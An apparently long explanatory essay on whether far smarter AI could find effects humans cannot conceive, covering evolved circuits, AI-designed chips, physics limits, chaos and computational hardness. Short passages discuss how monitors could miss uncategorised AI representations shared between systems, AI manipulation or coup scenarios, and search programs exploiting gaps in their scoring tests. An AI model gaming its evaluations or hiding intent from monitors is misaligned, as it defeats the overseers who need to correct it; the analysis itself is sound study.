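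Another reason the counting argument cannot settle whether people can follow an AI's discoveries is that it covers only whether a description exists, not whether people can understand it. A trained model is a computer file of finite length that fully determines how the model responds to any internal state. So every property the model uses has a finite description, but that description may be only a long list of numbers and instructions, which nobody could understand by reading.

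People may also lack a concept because they have never needed it. Pierucci and colleagues mention that Russian speakers must choose between separate words for lighter and darker blue, while English speakers can just say "blue". English speakers can learn the Russian distinction without much trouble. Similarly, people might be able to learn a representation that matches no human concept today if they were taught it, as the grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concepts. The claim that people could never grasp it is much stronger, because it requires human minds to be cognitively closed to it.

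Some existing tools can test how much of a model's internal activity people can put into words. Pierucci and colleagues describe Natural Language Autoencoders, which translate a pattern of activity into ordinary language and then try to reconstruct the pattern from the words alone. The closer the reconstruction, the more information survived the translation. Another tool, the Jacobian Lens, picks out patterns that make particular words more likely to appear later in the model's output, but these patterns are only part of the model's activity.

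Researchers could look for xeno-representations in whatever a pattern's description in words leaves out. But a reconstruction from that description may also be poor because the translator was bad, or because the pattern contained a lot of ordinary detail that would be tedious to describe. A better candidate would be a pattern that researchers could show reliably affected what the model did, but could not describe despite repeated attempts.

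Such a pattern could cause practical problems before anyone understood it. Pierucci and colleagues point out that people who monitor AI systems look for things they can name, such as deception or manipulation, and might overlook a distinction that fits none of their categories. They also suggest that such representations could spread between AI systems that work together, and that people reading the systems' messages would see only part of what was happening. Researchers could still switch off a suspicious pattern and compare the results, but they would notice a difference only if it affected something they had thought to measure.

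## Physical effects that automated search exploited and engineers had not considered

Any device has physical properties that its designers leave out of their drawings, whereas people know all the rules of chess and formal proof. A program that tries thousands of designs can find one that depends on those properties. Such cases are the closest existing evidence that a machine could get results in ways nobody had conceived, though most of the programs were quite simple.

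### A circuit that told two tones apart

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small logic cells that software can rewire. The circuit was confined to a 10 by 10 corner of the chip's 64 by 64 cells. A string of 1,800 bits determined what each of the 100 cells did and how it connected to its neighbours.

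The circuit had to distinguish two square-wave tones, at 1 and 10 kilohertz, by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock, or with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson provided neither. Each cell responded within a few nanoseconds, and the waves' periods were about 100,000 times longer. Many people thought the task was impossible.

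The search worked as follows:

1. A program generated 50 random strings of bits.
2. It loaded each string onto the real chip and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order.
3. It scored each circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones.
4. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. It made the other 49 by recombining strings, favouring those with high scores, and flipping two or three bits in each.
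5. It repeated steps 2 to 4 for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

The best circuit in the first generation produced 5 volts whatever its input. By generation 2,550 the output had waveforms that Thompson thought would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes that disappeared about 600 generations later.

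Thompson then held cells at a constant output to see which ones mattered, and found that the circuit needed only 32 of them. Several of these had no connection through which they could affect the circuit's output, yet holding one of them constant badly damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic fields.

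The circuit was also fragile. It worked over the range of about 10°C that the chip had been exposed to during the search, but it made small errors when Thompson put a 60-watt bulb beside it or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he loaded it onto a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent. Another circuit from the final generation happened to work almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit also did worse on another chip of the same model.

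Thompson and a colleague later explained part of how the circuit worked. Whenever the incoming wave went high, all activity in the circuit stopped within about 20 nanoseconds. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the wave going low, the output settled at the right voltage for the length of time the wave had been high. Something in the chip had recorded that time while the circuit was inactive. Their best guess was a stray capacitance that slowly charged or discharged, but neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate components reproduced the effect. They worked out how the rest of the circuit turned this small effect into a steady output. The apparently unconnected cells were next to signal paths whose exact delays mattered.

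This partial explanation let the researchers conclude that the circuit was very unlikely to fail suddenly after months of normal operation, because every wave reset it.

Thompson's circuit is an example of an unrecognisable option. An engineer who saw the wiring diagram would have ignored the unconnected cells, and a simulation would have predicted that the circuit would fail, because both lacked facts about that particular piece of silicon. So an option can be unrecognisable even when the process that found it has little or no intelligence.

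Thompson also explains that a person would not have designed such a circuit because they would have had to consider the electrical interactions between every piece of metal and silicon at once. Engineers avoid this by dividing a system into parts, restricting how the parts affect each other, and treating each finished part as a unit in a larger system. These restrictions kept engineers from exploring many designs that would work, but they also help a design work on every chip and at different temperatures.

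### The oscillator that became a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search that went wrong. Layzell wanted ten transistors to produce a steady 25-kilohertz signal without capacitors. A program connected the transistors through electronic switches on a circuit board, tested each arrangement and bred new ones from the best. Ten of the 20 runs produced a signal within 1 percent of the target frequency.

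Some other circuits scored highly because they amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory. An oscilloscope showed that they were not oscillating steadily. Metal tracks on the board acted as an aerial, and the extremely high resistance of an open switch made the input sensitive enough to pick up the signals.

The scoring rule made this possible. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so Layzell gave credit for any strong output, even noise, so that the search had something to build on. Each test also sampled the output for only two milliseconds, and the computers' signals were steady enough over that time for the radio to score well without oscillating itself.

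Other circuits depended on their surroundings too. Some worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because current was flowing through it to ground. Others stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Bird and Layzell could explain the radio fairly well but had more trouble explaining the successful oscillators. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected did not oscillate, and replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30 percent.

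Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could never have produced the radio in this way. A programmer has to specify which outside influences exist and how they affect the circuit, so a simulated circuit cannot use an influence that nobody included. They knew of only one earlier device that had developed a new sense by a similar process. In 1958 the cyberneticist Gordon Pask passed current through a dish of iron salt solution, in which metal threads grew and dissolved. He rewarded useful behaviour with more current, and in about half a day the threads could distinguish a 50 hertz tone from a 100 hertz tone.

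If Bird and Layzell are right, an AI that works only with a simulator can find new uses for the physics in the simulator, but it would need equipment, or at least records of other people's experiments, to discover physics that the programmers left out.

### Wireless chips without an explanation

Later searches have produced much sturdier devices. In December 2024, a team led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton published a method that takes hours to design wireless chips that would take people weeks, according to Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'*. A neural network predicts how a metal structure will handle radio signals, while an evolutionary algorithm generates variations and tests them, as *Researchers used deep learning and an evolutionary algorithm to design chips* explains. The method designs the chip as a whole instead of assembling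 it from familiar parts. The team made a handful of the chips, and they worked. Sengupta said that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better", quoted in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*.

*This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes a simpler method from the University of Southern California. Vinay Chenna, a doctoral student, divides up to seven layers of a chip into tiny pixels. His program starts from an ordinary shape, such as a spiral, and adds or removes metal at one random pixel at a time. It runs a full simulation after each change and keeps the change only if performance improves. It uses no neural network or examples of earlier designs. A commercial factory has made the chips using its standard process, and one of Chenna's power amplifiers is over 30 percent efficient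 and smaller than a grain of rice.

The finished layouts look like QR codes. In May 2026, neither Chenna nor his supervisor Hossein Hashemi, who has designed such chips for nearly 30 years, could explain why they work so well. They know the physical laws involved, because the simulator applies them, but they have no explanation shorter than the full calculation. An engineer might well reject one of these layouts on sight, but could run the simulator and see that it works, much as mathematicians could check the Riemann proof without following it.

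Chenna calculates that a single component can have 10^324 possible layouts. Just 1,076 pixels, each with or without metal, allow that many, since 2^1076 is about 10^324. His program tries thousands of layouts, a negligible share of the total. Nobody knows whether the best layout would be much better than the ones it finds or only slightly better.

### Detectors designed in a simulator

*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) reports a search for better ways to detect gravitational waves, the ripples in space-time that colliding black holes produce. The existing LIGO detectors send laser light along two four-kilometre arms and combine the returning beams to reveal tiny changes in the arms' lengths.

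Mirrors and beam splitters can be arranged in far too many ways to try one by one. Krenn and colleagues therefore started with a grid full of both and gave every component adjustable settings. A mirror set to let all the light through has no effect, so gradual changes to the settings could turn one layout into another. Their program, Urania, improved thousands of starting designs in small steps, using a simulator to calculate each design's sensitivity, and removed parts that made no difference. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, it found 50 designs that outperformed Voyager, a planned successor to the present LIGO detectors.

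The size of the improvement depends on the comparison. For the low frequencies expected from the earliest black holes, the best design was up to 9.5 times as sensitive as Voyager, but only 2.2 times as sensitive as a version of Voyager whose settings Krenn and colleagues had optimised for those frequencies. The most useful gain may be for studying what happens just after two neutron stars merge, where the best design was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the optimised Voyager. A detector that picks up mergers 4.1 times as far away covers about 69 (4.1³) times as much space, so it should observe roughly 69 times as many mergers.

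Krenn and colleagues later worked out how three of the designs work. In the supernova design, light pushes on mirrors weighing only ten grams, and their movement amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding little quantum noise. This is a new version of the "optical spring", which physicists had already applied to LIGO's standard layout. The researchers still find many of Urania's other tricks "completely alien" (Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*). A few designs might be used to upgrade existing detectors, but they would first have to pass tests (*AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones*).

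Urania also exploited weaknesses in its own test. The simulator calculated sensitivity at 100 separate frequencies. When Krenn and colleagues used fewer, the program found useless designs that were extremely sensitive at exactly those frequencies. The search also did not count noise from heat in the mirrors. The simplified designs had far too much of it, so the team had to optimise them again with longer minimum distances between mirrors. The evolved radio had similarly exploited a brief test. A surprisingly high score may therefore come from a gap in the test rather than from physics that people overlooked.

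### Known physics and unforeseen uses

None of these searches discovered a new law of physics. In 1996 engineers knew that neighbouring wires affect each other and that a strip of metal can act as an aerial. They normally tried to prevent both effects and had not expected a circuit to depend on them. Clarke's physicist of 1890, by contrast, did not know the relevant physics. The searches are therefore evidence that people have missed some uses of known physics, but they provide no evidence about how many laws remain undiscovered.

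Unforeseen uses of known physics could still be enough for premise 4 if some of them lead to effects that humans cannot conceive, but the searches provide no example of such an effect. People had asked for a tone detector, an amplifier and a more sensitive instrument, and could measure whether the searches had produced them. They recognised even the radio once they looked at an oscilloscope.

A system that understood these physical effects could go further than one that found them by trial and error. Trial and error usually needs a series of small improvements, each scoring better than the last. Thompson's earlier attempts failed because he scored only whether the voltage was above or below a threshold, which gave no credit for slight progress. Many useful machines can't be reached through such a series. For example, an air conditioner with half its parts missing doesn't cool a room at all,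 but someone who knows how pressure affects boiling can design the whole machine at once.

Understanding a physical effect would also make it easier to use elsewhere. Thompson planned to make his circuits more robust by testing each one on about ten chips at different temperatures, hoping evolution would find a design that worked on all of them. A designer who knew what was keeping time in the silicon could calculate how it varied between chips and correct for the variation. Someone who understood the accidental radio could build a receiver into equipment that nobody expected to contain one.

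Understanding a weak effect would not make it strong, though. A circuit can use stray capacitance to tell two tones apart, but understanding that capacitance better would not turn it into a source of power. The detectors' gains are larger, but they come from expensive instruments with arms kilometres long.

AI systems that can draw on written engineering knowledge have begun to do this kind of work. *AI-driven technique could help engineers design analog chips faster* (Zewe, 2026) reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology can train a small model to design analogue circuits at least as well as the leading language models. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) describes a startup whose AI agents designed a new processor architecture after people had chosen the 25 programs it should run well. Engineers could test how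 well such a system understands a design by asking it to predict, before anyone builds the device, the temperature at which the device will fail and what will go wrong first. Thompson's program could not have made these predictions, because it could only load the circuit onto the chip and measure the result.

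## What physics, chaos and computational difficulty rule out

Premise 4 is that the world still holds effects that humans cannot conceive. This requires headroom, meaning room to perform better than people do. If people were already close to the best possible performance at everything, an AI would have nothing left to find. Headroom is not sufficient, since an AI might greatly outperform people at things they can conceive of. But researchers can estimate headroom, whereas they cannot list effects that no one has conceived.

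A task can leave little room to improve on human performance, either because people already do it almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or because it is so hard that no mind could do much better.

### The laws of everyday matter

In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), the physicist Sean Carroll argues that physicists completely know the fundamental laws behind everyday life. These laws, together called the Core Theory, are the Standard Model, which describes the known particles and most of the forces between them, and Einstein's theory of gravity where gravity is fairly weak. His claim does not cover dark matter, black holes or the first moments of the universe, and he does not think physics is nearly finished.

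His argument runs as follows:

1. Whatever the deepest theory of nature turns out to be, at low energies it should look like a quantum field theory, the type of theory to which the Core Theory belongs. This follows (though not rigorously) from a few principles that experiments have confirmed very precisely, including quantum mechanics and relativity.
2. A theory of this type comes with a maximum energy per particle, below which its predictions should hold. Experiments have tested the Core Theory up to about 10^11 electronvolts (eV).
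3. Everyday processes involve far less energy. The bond between two carbon atoms has an energy of 3.6 eV, and the fusion of two heavy hydrogen nuclei releases about 18 million eV. Carroll generously sets the everyday limit at 10^9 eV, a hundredth of the energy that physicists have tested.
4. An unknown particle or force could still play a part. But any particle that affects electrons should also appear when electrons collide with their antiparticles, so accelerators can search for it.

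These searches rule out any unknown light particle that interacts with matter as strongly as a neutrino does. About 10^21 neutrinos pass through a person in a lifetime, and roughly one of them hits an atom in the body. Any new force with a range of more than a tenth of a millimetre would have to be weaker than gravity, and two people standing side by side do not notice the gravity between them.

If Carroll is right, astrology is false, and an AI on a sealed computer could not influence anyone through a force that physicists have missed. New fundamental physics would also have little practical use. The last such discovery that engineers used was arguably the pion, a particle found in 1947. Undiscovered particles either require an accelerator costing billions to produce or barely interact with ordinary matter. Lasers and microchips, by contrast, came from new uses of known laws.

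Known physics also limits how large another surprise like nuclear energy could be. Arthur C. Clarke's physicist of 1890 would have been wrong by a factor of more than a million about the energy in uranium. But fission releases only about a thousandth of the energy equivalent of the uranium's mass, given by *E* = *mc*². No fuel can release more than the full energy equivalent of its mass, so none could release more than about a thousand times as much energy per kilogram as uranium.

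Carroll concedes he has no proof. For example, a force might depend on how particles are arranged, so that a human brain would produce it but a melon made of the same particles would not. He sees little reason to expect this, but he knows of no one who has investigated it carefully.

### Lead, gold and undiscovered machines

Chemists can rule out recipes that nobody has tried. A lead nucleus has 82 protons and a gold nucleus has 79, so turning lead into gold means removing three protons, and removing each one takes several million eV. Chemical reactions rearrange electrons, with energies of a few eV, and leave nuclei unchanged. No sequence of reactions can therefore make gold from lead, however ingenious the chemist. Physicists have made minute amounts of gold from lead in particle accelerators.

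Physical laws can also limit how efficient a machine can be. An air conditioner that keeps a room at 25°C when it is 35°C outside can move at most *T*/(*T*ₒ − *T*) units of heat per unit of electricity, where *T* and *T*ₒ are the indoor and outdoor temperatures measured from absolute zero. That is 298/10, or about 30. A good household air conditioner moves three or four, so a superintelligence could make one at most about eight times as efficient. To do better than that, it would have to keep the room cool some other way, such as with better insulation.

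Known physical laws don't settle most questions about what people could build. If a proposed device breaks no known law, showing that no arrangement of atoms would work requires knowing what every possible arrangement does. Even a single component of a wireless chip has too many possible layouts for anyone to check them all.

Carroll's *Seriously, The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life* (2010) compares this to the difference between knowing the rules of chess and being a grandmaster. He expects known laws to account for high-temperature superconductors and human consciousness, though nobody yet understands how. A reader objected that nobody could have predicted much of the physics of solids and liquids from the fundamental laws alone, and that the tools physicists developed for it should count as new physics.

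The tenth-century householder lacked this kind of knowledge, since the link between pressure and boiling point follows from how molecules behave and is not a fundamental law. Carroll's argument therefore leaves plenty of room for unrecognisable options, though they would have to depend on unfamiliar behaviour of familiar matter.

### Earlier claims that physics was complete

The obvious reply to Carroll is that people have thought this before. *Physics of Everday Life* (2019), a post on the blog Bill Gasarch shares with Lance Fortnow, suggests that the ancient Greeks and Newton's successors would have said the same. It adds that everyday life changes and now includes satellite navigation, which depends on relativity. A reader recalls that in 1874 the physicist Philipp von Jolly advised the young Max Planck, who later founded quantum theory, against a career in physics because he thought almost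 everything was already known.

*Seriously, The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life* answers that in 1900 anyone could have pointed to ordinary things that physics failed to explain, such as why the sun shines or why tables are solid. Carroll knows of nothing comparable today. One commenter objected that physicists of the time did not regard those questions as serious gaps, and that today's physicists may also be underrating the gaps in current physics.

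Carroll's later paper gives the better answer that the Core Theory comes with a limit, an energy below which it should hold, and everyday life is well below it. Newton's law of gravity included no indication of where it would fail. It might have broken down when gravity was very strong or very weak, at high speeds, or for antimatter, and only experiments could show where. This makes the current situation different from that of 1874, though the difference depends on the general principles behind quantum field theory, which could be wrong.

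### What the empty sky suggests

If physics allowed something spectacular, such as travel faster than light, an older civilisation might have discovered it and reached Earth by now. Astronomers have seen no sign of such a civilisation, which is weak evidence against the most extravagant ideas about what a superintelligence could do.

Suppose someone gives faster-than-light travel a 10 percent chance of being possible. They also think that, if it is possible, there is a 30 percent chance that visitors would already have made themselves obvious. If it is impossible, there would be no visitors. After seeing none, they should lower the 10 percent to

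(0.1 × 0.7)/(0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 1),

or about 7 percent. The change is small because there may be no other civilisations nearby, or they may have no wish to travel. There is also a selection effect. If fast-spreading civilisations usually prevent new ones from arising where they settle, anyone who looks up and wonders about aliens will tend to live in a region that none has reached. And an empty sky says nothing about abilities that would be invisible from a distance, such as curing diseases or manipulating people.

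### Why forecasts run out

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything at one instant. He wrote that the future would be as plain to it as the past. Any real intelligence has to work from measurements, which always contain some error. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially until the forecast is useless.

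Let *δ* be the error in the initial measurement and *λ* the rate at which errors grow, known as the Lyapunov exponent. While the error is still small, its size after a time *t* is roughly

*δ* e^(*λt*).

Let *Δ* be the largest error that someone using the forecast can tolerate. The forecast stops being useful at the time *T* when the error reaches *Δ*, so *δ* e^(*λT*) = *Δ*. Dividing both sides by *δ* and taking natural logarithms gives the forecast horizon:

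*T* = (1/*λ*) ln(*Δ*/*δ*).

The error doubles every (ln 2)/*λ*. Measuring a thousand times more precisely cuts *δ* to a thousandth of its size, which adds (ln 1000)/*λ* to the horizon. That is about ten doubling times (ln 1000 / ln 2 ≈ 9.97), however precise the measurements were before.

Suppose that errors in temperature double every day and a half, that the initial readings are accurate to 0.1°C, and that a forecast is useless once it is wrong by 10°C. Forecasts would then be useful for about 10 days. Readings a thousand times more accurate would extend this to 25 days, and readings a million times more accurate to 40. Better readings help less in the real atmosphere, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow much faster and then spread to larger ones. Conventional forecasts become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days, and meteorologists usually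 put the ultimate limit for day-to-day weather at around two weeks. More intelligence cannot remove the initial error, because quantum mechanics makes it impossible to measure everything with perfect precision at once.

AI has nevertheless improved hurricane forecasts. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025, and Google DeepMind's model soon became one of the best at predicting where storms would go.

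These gains are consistent with the formula. If errors double every day and a half, cutting the error by only 37 percent gains a day. Hurricane forecasts for the next few days were also well short of the two-week limit, and part of their error came from flaws in the atmospheric models, which better models can correct. An extra day's warning can save many lives, but the same progress would not let anyone forecast in June where a hurricane will come ashore in September.

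### Doing well without omniscience

Some researchers conclude from the study of chaos that a superintelligence would not be omniscient, and that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in dealing with chaotic systems. They accept that a superintelligence might predict averages well, as climate scientists do, but in some systems even the averages drift unpredictably. They also apply the argument to people. Single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, though nobody knows how much this affects the brain as a whole. If it strongly affects behaviour, no system could predict in detail how someone would respond, which would make precise, long-term control of that person harder.

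Critics reply that an AI could far exceed humans without being omniscient. They imagine an AI that could do the work of ten trillion unusually capable people, each thinking a hundred times faster than normal. It would still not know next month's weather, but it would have an enormous advantage over humanity.

Such an AI could also choose plans that do not depend on forecasts, as people do when they build roofs and store grain. A good pinball player cannot calculate where the ball will be after a dozen bounces, so the player tries to keep it within reach of the flippers. Similarly, a confidence trickster doesn't have to predict every word a victim will say, because the trickster can listen and adjust.

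Chaos can even help someone who can keep intervening, because small pushes have large effects. In the early 1980s NASA used very little fuel to send an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet, by making small corrections that the gravity of the Earth and Moon amplified. But nothing opposed those corrections. In a contest, opponents who watch closely and respond quickly can cancel a push without much intelligence, as a thermostat cancels the effect of an open window.

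The critics seem to be right that chaos sets no useful limit on an AI's overall ability. But it does make some scenarios implausible, such as an AI planting one carefully worded rumour and counting on it to cause a particular coup five years later with no further attention. Long-running plans in chaotic systems need monitoring and correction, which gives people more chances to notice them.

### Problems that are hard for any computer

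Some problems are hard even for someone who has all the relevant information. Computer scientists call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve fast, and NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution fast. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which may take a long time to solve but only seconds to check. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for solving every problem in NP.

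Dividing guests between two rooms so that as many quarrelling pairs as possible are separated is an example of Max-Cut, an NP-hard problem. With 100 guests there are about 6 × 10^29 possible divisions, and a computer that tried 10^18 of them every second would take about 20,000 years to try them all. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more guests in the same time, because each extra guest doubles the number of divisions. Errors in weather forecasts also grow exponentially, so more accurate thermometers improve forecasts only a little.

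The host might settle for a good division instead of the best one. Tossing a coin for each guest separates half the quarrelling pairs on average. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a fast method that guarantees about 87.9 percent of the best possible number. *Max-Cut without the Unique Games crutch* shows that as recently as August 2026 mathematicians had proved only that guaranteeing more than 94.1 percent was NP-hard, so a fast method might still have guaranteed 90 percent. OpenAI released proofs in October that closed this gap. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), guaranteeing any fixed share above Goemans and Williamson's is NP-hard.

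That result has its own direct proof, but it also follows from the Unique Games theorem, which OpenAI released in the same batch. In a unique game, each rule links two variables, and choosing a value for one determines the value of the other. A computer can easily check whether all the rules can hold together by trying each value for one variable and following the consequences. Under the theorem, when they cannot all hold, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which at least 99 percent of the rules can hold together from games in which at most 1 percent can. The same is true for thresholds any closer to 100 and 0 percent, provided that the variables can take enough different values.

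As Aaronson explains, the theorem implies that for a range of optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to improve even slightly on semidefinite programming, one of the field's main tools. Goemans and Williamson's method uses this tool. *OpenAI Math Collection* lists a similar limit for Vertex Cover, the problem of placing as few guards as possible at the junctions of a network so that every corridor has a guard on at least one end. A simple method never uses more than twice the minimum number of guards, but guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard.

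If P differs from NP, these limits apply to every algorithm an AI could run on an ordinary computer, and people had already reached them on a few precisely defined tasks by 1995.

### How much the hardness results limit an AI

No one has proved the assumption that P differs from NP. At the end of November 2026, Aaronson was 96 percent confident in it. He had lowered his confidence from 97 to 95 percent after AI systems refuted a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it after they proved Leslie Valiant's conjecture about the permanent. According to Basu and Sabin, he now thinks a proof that P differs from NP is not far off.

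The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that any method for solving satisfiability, a standard logic puzzle, must take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Computer scientists had relied on it since 1999 to argue that many other problems were hard, but it was false. An AI might likewise overturn other limits that rest on unproved assumptions.

But overturning a theoretical limit may change nothing in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new method is no better than trying every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. Basu and Sabin point out that even a proof that P equals NP might not provide a method fast enough to use.

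Hardness results also rule out only fast methods that work well on every input. Any fast method will do badly on some inputs, but those may be ones that nobody cares about. The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of points, is NP-hard, yet in 2006 a team found the provably shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip. Predicting how a protein folds is NP-hard in simplified models, yet cells fold proteins all the time, and DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts many of their shapes accurately. Evolution has favoured proteins that fold reliably, and an engineer, human or artificial, can likewise choose designs that are easy to analyse.

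Encryption depends on a different sort of difficulty, because a code has to be hard to break nearly every time. Many widely used codes rely on problems that nobody has shown to be NP-hard, so they could fail even if P differs from NP. Basu and Sabin write that, as of 28 November, no AI system had publicly broken a widely used modern code.

If P differs from NP, some problems have solutions that a computer can check quickly but cannot find quickly. An AI with better methods might find some of these solutions when people could not. People could still check them, so the solutions themselves would be unforeseen options at most.

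### Headroom by domain

Headroom is probably small where people or their machines are already close to a mathematical or physical limit. It is large where something already performs far better than people or their inventions do. Bowhead whales, for example, can live for more than 200 years, so physics doesn't prevent a large mammal from ageing much more slowly than humans. Where there is no known limit and no example of better performance, the headroom is unknown.

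| Domain | Headroom | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses, planetary motion | Little | People already do almost perfectly |
| Chess | Little above the best programs | Perfect play probably leads to a draw |
| Daily weather more than two weeks ahead | Little | Errors grow exponentially |
| Max-Cut with a guarantee for every input | None for fast methods, if P differs from NP | The 1995 method already reaches the limit |
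| Mathematical proof | Much | In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that had defeated people for decades |
| Slowing human ageing | Much | Other mammals age far more slowly |
| Chip and instrument design | Probably much | Searches that tried a tiny share of the possible designs beat human ones |
| Persuasion | Unknown | Nobody has a theory of the most persuasive message possible |
| New materials | Unknown | The laws are known, but most of their consequences are not |
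| Breaking widely used codes | Unknown | Nobody has proved that the codes are secure |

Headroom is the room left for progress towards a goal, so every row of the table names a goal that people already have. A table drawn up in the tenth century might have listed cooler houses and faster ships, but it would have left out the stock market crash. Large headroom in medicine or materials makes it likely that people have not conceived of many of the available ways to reach those goals. It is weaker evidence for effects that people cannot conceive at all, because people could not list such effects in a table.

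## What a large jump in practical reach would require

Practical reach depends on tools, resources and time as well as knowledge. A tenth-century householder who learned all of modern thermodynamics overnight would still have had no compressor, suitable refrigerant or electricity. The householder might have managed to build a cool room, but only with a rich patron and forty years of work.

Premise 5 is that an AI far more intelligent than humans could, in practice, reach some of the effects that humans cannot conceive. For greater intelligence to bring such a large jump in practical reach, five things would have to be true:

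1. There are valuable options that nobody has found.
2. The system can find them by thinking, running simulations and studying existing data, without long experiments.
3. It can get things built, by machines or by people.
4. Nobody who wants to stop it succeeds.
5. It stays ahead of people who use AI themselves.

Resistance and rivalry matter mainly for effects that somebody would want to prevent, and a cure for Alzheimer's disease would probably meet little of either. The easiest condition to accept is that undiscovered options exist, since there seems to be much room for improvement in slowing ageing and designing chips. Most of the disagreement is about the other conditions.

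### Physics from a falling apple

In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that a powerful mind would need very little data. People in the story receive a coded message at one bit per second. They notice that it nearly repeats after 16,384 bits, and from regularities like this they begin to work out what it depicts. Yudkowsky then claims that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might not be the leading hypothesis.

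In 2023 the pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, examined this claim in detail. He accepts that a system could learn a great deal from a few frames. If the pattern on a red patch shifts more in the middle than at the edges, the patch is probably a solid object turning in three dimensions. A third frame can show that the object is speeding up. But later frames soon add very little new information, and frame 2,001 adds almost none.

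Gravity is much harder to infer. Newton's theory is that masses attract each other, yet two apples falling side by side do not visibly move together. Suppose that each has a mass of 0.1 kilograms and that they are half a metre apart. The force between them is

*F* = *Gm*²/*r*² = (6.67 × 10^−11 × 0.1²)/0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10^−12 newtons.

Dividing the gravitational force between the apples by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10^−11 metres per second squared. A gentle breeze pushes an apple several billion times harder than this force does. In ten seconds each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres towards the other, roughly a fifty-thousandth of the width of a hair. titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of a division error, but no webcam could detect either distance.

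To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the system would have to postulate an unseen object about 10^25 times heavier than anything in the picture. It could explain the fall more simply by supposing that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. Much of the early evidence for general relativity came from astronomy, such as a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century that Newton's theory could not explain.

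One possible defence of Yudkowsky is that a few images contain, in principle, more than enough information to single out general relativity from all the other laws of the same length. The images contain megabytes, while a programmer could probably write down the equations in less than a kilobyte. But a law can't be used to predict pixels without a description of the camera, the planet and the apple, and most of the information in the images is about things like the apple's skin. titotal also reveals that the apple and grass in his own illustrations were computer graphics, made with software that included neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

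Yudkowsky may still be right that general relativity would be on the system's list of candidate theories. Einstein started from the idea that, in a small closed room, gravity feels just like acceleration, so a system that took seriously the possibility of an accelerating spaceship would have made a start. But nobody can build anything with a theory that is one of thousands of candidates. The system would need observations that ruled out the others.

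### How much existing data contain

Real AI systems have far more to work with than three frames of video, since they can read the results of centuries of experiments. titotal agrees that an AI with the same information people had could have worked out the laws of physics much faster than they did. A large jump in practical reach would therefore depend on how many undiscovered options can be worked out from existing data.

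Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks there are hundreds of such discoveries in biology alone. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he cites CRISPR, a gene-editing method that scientists adapted from a defence bacteria use against viruses. He says biologists had known of the bacterial system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. He adds that a few researchers, often the same people repeatedly, make most of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long searches.

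The history of CRISPR only partly supports him. In 1987 researchers noticed strange repeated sequences in bacterial DNA but didn't know what they were for. In 2005 several teams searched databases of known genes and found that the stretches between the repeats matched DNA from viruses. A fast enough reader might have made that discovery as soon as the data were available. But it took an experiment in 2007 to show that the system protects bacteria, and several more years of laboratory work to identify the parts that a gene editor needs. An AI in 1987 could not have worked all of this out by reasoning alone.

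Simulation can sometimes replace experiments. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts AlphaZero, which surpassed every human at chess after three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which took about 20 years because the company had to test each stage on real roads. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some with 10 or 20 hours at the wheel. Any limit on how quickly a system can learn to drive must therefore allow learning at least that fast, and the project expects AI systems to need less and less data.

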